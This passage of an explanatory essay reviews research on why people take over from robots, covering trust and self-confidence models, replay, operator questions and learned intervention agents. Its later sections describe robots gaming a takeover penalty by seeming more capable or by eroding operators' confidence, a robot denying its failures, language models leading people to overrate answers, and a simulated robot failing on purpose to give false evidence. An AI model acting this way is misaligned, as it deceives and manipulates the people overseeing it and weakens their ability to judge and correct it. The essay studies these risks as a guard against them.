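| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Trust is a hidden number from 1 to 7 that shifts after each outcome. It determines b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a given object. The probability that the person leaves the robot alone is then

P(leave alone) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = b × (score for success) + (1 − b) × (score for failure)

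For the glass, V is 12b − 9, so a person is equally likely to step in or not when b is 0.75. They leave the robot alone 86% of the time when b is 0.9, but only 14% when b is 0.6. Even at 0.6, they would let it take a bottle 65% of the time, because dropping a bottle carries no penalty.

The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust. If someone stops it from taking the glass, the low levels become more likely. It then plans the order in which to take the objects to get the highest total score, taking into account how each outcome will change the person's trust.

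Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos online. Adding trust improved the log-likelihood from −156.40 to −153.37, a small gain for a model with more parameters.

The plan it produced still led to significantly higher team scores than a version that ignored trust, both in an online experiment with 201 people and in a laboratory experiment with 20. The robot always succeeded in both. The version that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most, while the version that modelled trust moved the bottles first and the glass last. Online, this reduced takeovers by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. In the laboratory, with a real robot, nobody took over for the can, and takeovers for the glass fell by 71%.

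The robot could infer trust because Chen and colleagues had specified the rewards and told participants what they were. With the participants' wishes fixed, a takeover could only reflect their beliefs or chance. If Dan sat at this table, the robot would mistake his dislike of its movements for distrust and try to gain his trust by moving bottles. Chen and colleagues suggest learning the rewards from demonstrations, but if the robot had to learn them from the takeovers, it would again be unable to tell beliefs from wishes.

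### What a self-confidence state would need

Stepping in always scores 0 in this task because the person never drops anything, so the model doesn't include self-confidence. One could add it by letting m be the person's estimate of their own chance of moving the glass safely, with the same penalty of 9 for breaking it. Stepping in is then worth −9 × (1 − m), and the advantage of leaving the robot alone becomes 12b − 9m.

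This extension is an inference from the model, and it suggests that the two beliefs would be hard to separate. Someone who rates the robot at 0.6 and themselves at 1.0 and someone who rates the robot at 0.45 and themselves at 0.8 both get −1.8, so both leave the robot alone 14% of the time. Using the fish can instead makes little difference, because the probabilities are then 40% and 38%, and an observer would need thousands of choices to tell them apart reliably.

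An event that changes one belief and not the other would help. Watching the robot succeed should mainly change b, and practising by hand should mainly change m. The experiment would need a manual task that people can fail at and, ideally, direct ratings of self-confidence. Williams and colleagues had such ratings for their computer game and still couldn't clearly identify trust when self-confidence was low. They left using their model to correct either belief for future work.

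### Finding out what the automation would have done

After a takeover, the robot's own attempt never happens, so the record contains only the operator's result. A designer with a good simulator could restart the task from the moment of the takeover and let the automation finish it. With a physical robot, the designer could sometimes recreate the situation and let the robot handle it.

For Carla's first kitchen, the comparison would show that the robot succeeds 95% of the time and Carla 90%. This identifies the takeovers that the risk of broken glass can't justify, though it doesn't show why she stepped in. In those cases, a learner could leave the reward unchanged until it had other evidence about her reason. Replaying periods without takeovers would also reveal the problem in the second kitchen, where Carla should have stepped in but didn't.

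The closer the robot's and the operator's success rates are, the more data it takes to tell them apart. By a standard calculation, detecting the difference between 95% and 90% with 80% reliability takes about 435 attempts by each, while detecting the difference between 60% and 90% takes about 32. Replay is therefore much better at finding a bad robot that an operator trusts than at telling which of the two is better when their success rates are close.

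The operator and the robot must also be compared from the same starting states. Operators often step in when things are already going badly, so comparing their results with the robot's average would make them look worse than they are. Scoring a replay only on broken glass will also count Dan's takeovers as mistakes, even though he got what he wanted.

### Changing what the operator knows

Another option is to change the operator's beliefs while keeping the task and the robot the same. If Carla sees a reliable record of the robot's results and her estimate of its success rate moves halfway from 80% to 95%, her perceived gain falls to 0.075 × 20 = 1.5 and she stops taking over. Dan already knows the record, so he keeps taking over. The change in takeovers would distinguish distrust from dislike, but overconfidence could still confound this test. With a glass worth 60, an operator who knows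 that the robot succeeds 95% of the time but believes their own attempts never fail has a perceived gain of 3, so designers would have to show operators their own record as well.

This diagnostic is an inference from the models, but Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, ran a related experiment with advice from a robot. The main analysis covered 196 people who searched simulated buildings for gunmen. Before each search, the robot recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen while wearing light armour added 20 seconds. At low transparency, people saw only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot detected, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building as well.

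More information often lowered trust. In three of the four combinations of recommendation and recent experience, people were most likely to move from high trust to low when transparency was high.

This was probably an improvement. Gunmen were present in half of the buildings, so after a recommendation of light armour there was a 30% chance of meeting them. Wearing light armour then took an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Without further information, people should have rejected every recommendation of light armour, but nobody had told them how often the robot was wrong. People made the best decisions at high transparency, but they also took longest to respond.

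Akash and colleagues then built a controller that chose the level of transparency from its estimates of trust and workload. Both accuracy and speed fell between their values under constant low and constant high transparency. A designer could use the controller to choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but still had to trade one for the other.

The experiment can't fully separate trust from other reasons for rejecting advice. Akash and colleagues inferred trust from whether people agreed with the robot, and trust in their model is almost the same thing as agreement: people with high trust agreed 98% of the time, and people with low trust disagreed more than 99% of the time. The thermal images also let people judge the building for themselves, which may have raised their self-confidence. Showing people only the robot's past results would be a cleaner test.

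### Asking why

Operators could also explain their takeovers. Carla could say that she expected a breakage, and Dan could say that the arm swung too much. The learner could then show Carla the robot's record and change how the robot moves for Dan.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested targeted questions as a way to resolve a similar ambiguity in demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may pass a laptop at varying distances because they don't care about the laptop, or because they are concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Their model gives each feature of the task a weight for how much the person cares about it, and multiplies that weight by how much attention the person paid to the feature. If the person paid no attention to a feature, every possible weight for it fits the demonstrations equally well.

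The system looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after these explanations than after only watching the robot or getting no guidance.

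Applying this to takeovers is an extrapolation. Asking the operator would make sense only when the possible reasons for a takeover call for different changes, and one question might cover a run of takeovers that came from the same lingering belief.

The answers would need checking, though. A driver who grabs the wheel in half a second may have no reason in mind and make one up afterwards. A question about how the arm swings may also make an operator notice the swing for the first time. And even if the operator sincerely reports a belief, the learner would still need to check whether that belief was true.

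### Letting a learned agent decide when to step in

If operators' timing is hard to interpret, a designer might stop relying on it. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a robot arm with a second learning system, the intervention agent, which decides what controls the arm. It can leave control with the policy the robot is learning, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a program that plans the task from the positions of the objects. It learns which choice works best from the task reward, and is penalised each time it uses assistance.

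If assistance works well early on, an agent like this may keep choosing it and never discover that the policy has improved, just as an operator who has stopped using a machine may never learn that it has got better. Lin and colleagues therefore test the policy by forcing periods without assistance. The policy passes if it completes the task, or if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. After several passes in a row, the periods get longer. These tests on the real robot provide some of the evidence that replay would.

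Across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the trained policies succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best earlier methods. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, versus 54% with HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on an operator for routine corrections.

Most of the assistance had become automatic, but it was still needed, with people and programs together controlling 56% of steps. On a ring-moving task, however, the learned policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0 to 88%. Lin and colleagues did not test how much the unassisted periods contributed.

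The system still relies on human judgement. People define success, provide the demonstrations, design the planning program and set the penalties for assistance. A person can also override the robot for safety, and that decision still depends on trust and self-confidence. The system adds the person's actions during an override to its demonstrations, and an override can end an unassisted test early. A nervous operator could therefore make a competent policy look unready, though the effect should be small because there are so few overrides.

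The method starts with a known reward, so it doesn't infer the operator's wishes from takeovers. It would learn that a ring has reached its peg but not that Dan hates how the arm got there.

### Fewer takeovers without a better robot

These remedies assume that the robot hasn't learned to change the operator's beliefs to improve its own score, but training can reward it for doing so. Korkmaz and Bıyık describe methods that penalise the robot for takeovers, and RLIF does the same. Anything that lowers the operator's perceived gain from taking over or raises the takeover cost will then improve the robot's score.

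Suppose Carla comes to see the second kitchen accurately, with a glass still worth 20 and a takeover still costing 2. She now takes over every time. There are several ways to stop her:

| Change | Robot's real success | Carla's estimate of the robot | Carla's estimate of herself | Takeovers per 100 glasses | Average loss per glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 90% | 100 | 4 |
| The robot improves | 85% | 85% | 90% | 0 | 3 |
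| The robot only looks better | 60% | 85% | 90% | 0 | 8 |
| Carla loses confidence | 60% | 60% | 65% | 0 | 8 |
| Taking over costs 7 | 60% | 60% | 90% | 0 | 8 |

A robot trained only to avoid takeovers would value the last four rows equally. In three of them, Carla's losses double.

This is an inference from the takeover formula, and a robot can exploit it only if its actions affect the operator's beliefs or the cost of taking over. If confident-looking movements happen to be followed by fewer takeovers, ordinary reinforcement learning will make them more common, even if the robot has no plan to deceive anyone. Something similar has happened with ratings. Lang and Forré cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models led people with limited time or competence to overrate answers and programs.

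One precaution is to reward the robot for results measured independently of the operator and to treat the number of takeovers as a measure of workload. UniIntervene++ comes close to this, because it penalizes its intervention agent for automatic assistance but not for human overrides.

### Calibrating operators and persuading them

Calibrating an operator means moving their beliefs closer to the robot's real capabilities, while persuading them means moving their beliefs in whichever direction produces the desired behaviour. When a good robot faces a distrustful operator, both mean raising trust, so an experiment in which the robot always succeeds, such as Chen and colleagues' with the bottles-first robot, can't distinguish them. The difference shows when the robot is worse than the operator thinks, because calibrating then means lowering trust.

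In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), sixteen people in an online hospital simulation chose, 60 times each, whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or to drive it themselves by remote control. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. After each failure, it either explained what had happened, briefly or at length, apologised and promised to do better, or denied that it had made a mistake.

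According to a model fitted to the participants' choices, people with high trust kept it after 88% of denials, 83% of short explanations, 74% of long explanations and 67% of apologies. Once trust was low, a long explanation was the most likely to restore it, but did so only 10% of the time. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 16 participants, and it did not include a condition in which the robot stayed silent.

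People with high trust nearly always used the automatic mode, even though it earned fewer delivery points on average than driving by hand. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failure lost 100, so with a 75% success rate the automatic mode averaged 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. Driving by hand always earned 30. On delivery points alone, people should have used the automatic mode only if it succeeded at least 87% of the time. The most effective message for preserving trust therefore helped to keep people using the lower-scoring mode. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

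Some robots already plan how to change people's beliefs. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. Drivers who learn that a car always gives way may stop letting it in. The controller estimates how timid the driver thinks the car is, and its objective penalises being seen as easy to exploit. It also penalises erratic behaviour, which earlier controllers had used to keep drivers uncertain. In a user study, people trusted it more than those earlier controllers, and it performed its task about as well. Nobody was supervising the car, but a robot could use the same kind of planning to influence a supervisor.

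In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, a robot that planned for the highest team score lowered a simulated person's trust on purpose. The simulation assumed that the robot would break the wine glass 90% of the time and allowed it to fail deliberately with any object. The robot reached for the fish can first. If the person let it continue, it inferred that their trust was too high and dropped the harmless bottles so that they would stop it from taking the glass. Its average score was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust.

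The person makes the right decision about the glass because of false evidence about the bottles. Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because their arm couldn't talk. A warning that the robot usually breaks glasses could prompt the same takeover and leave the person with accurate beliefs about both.
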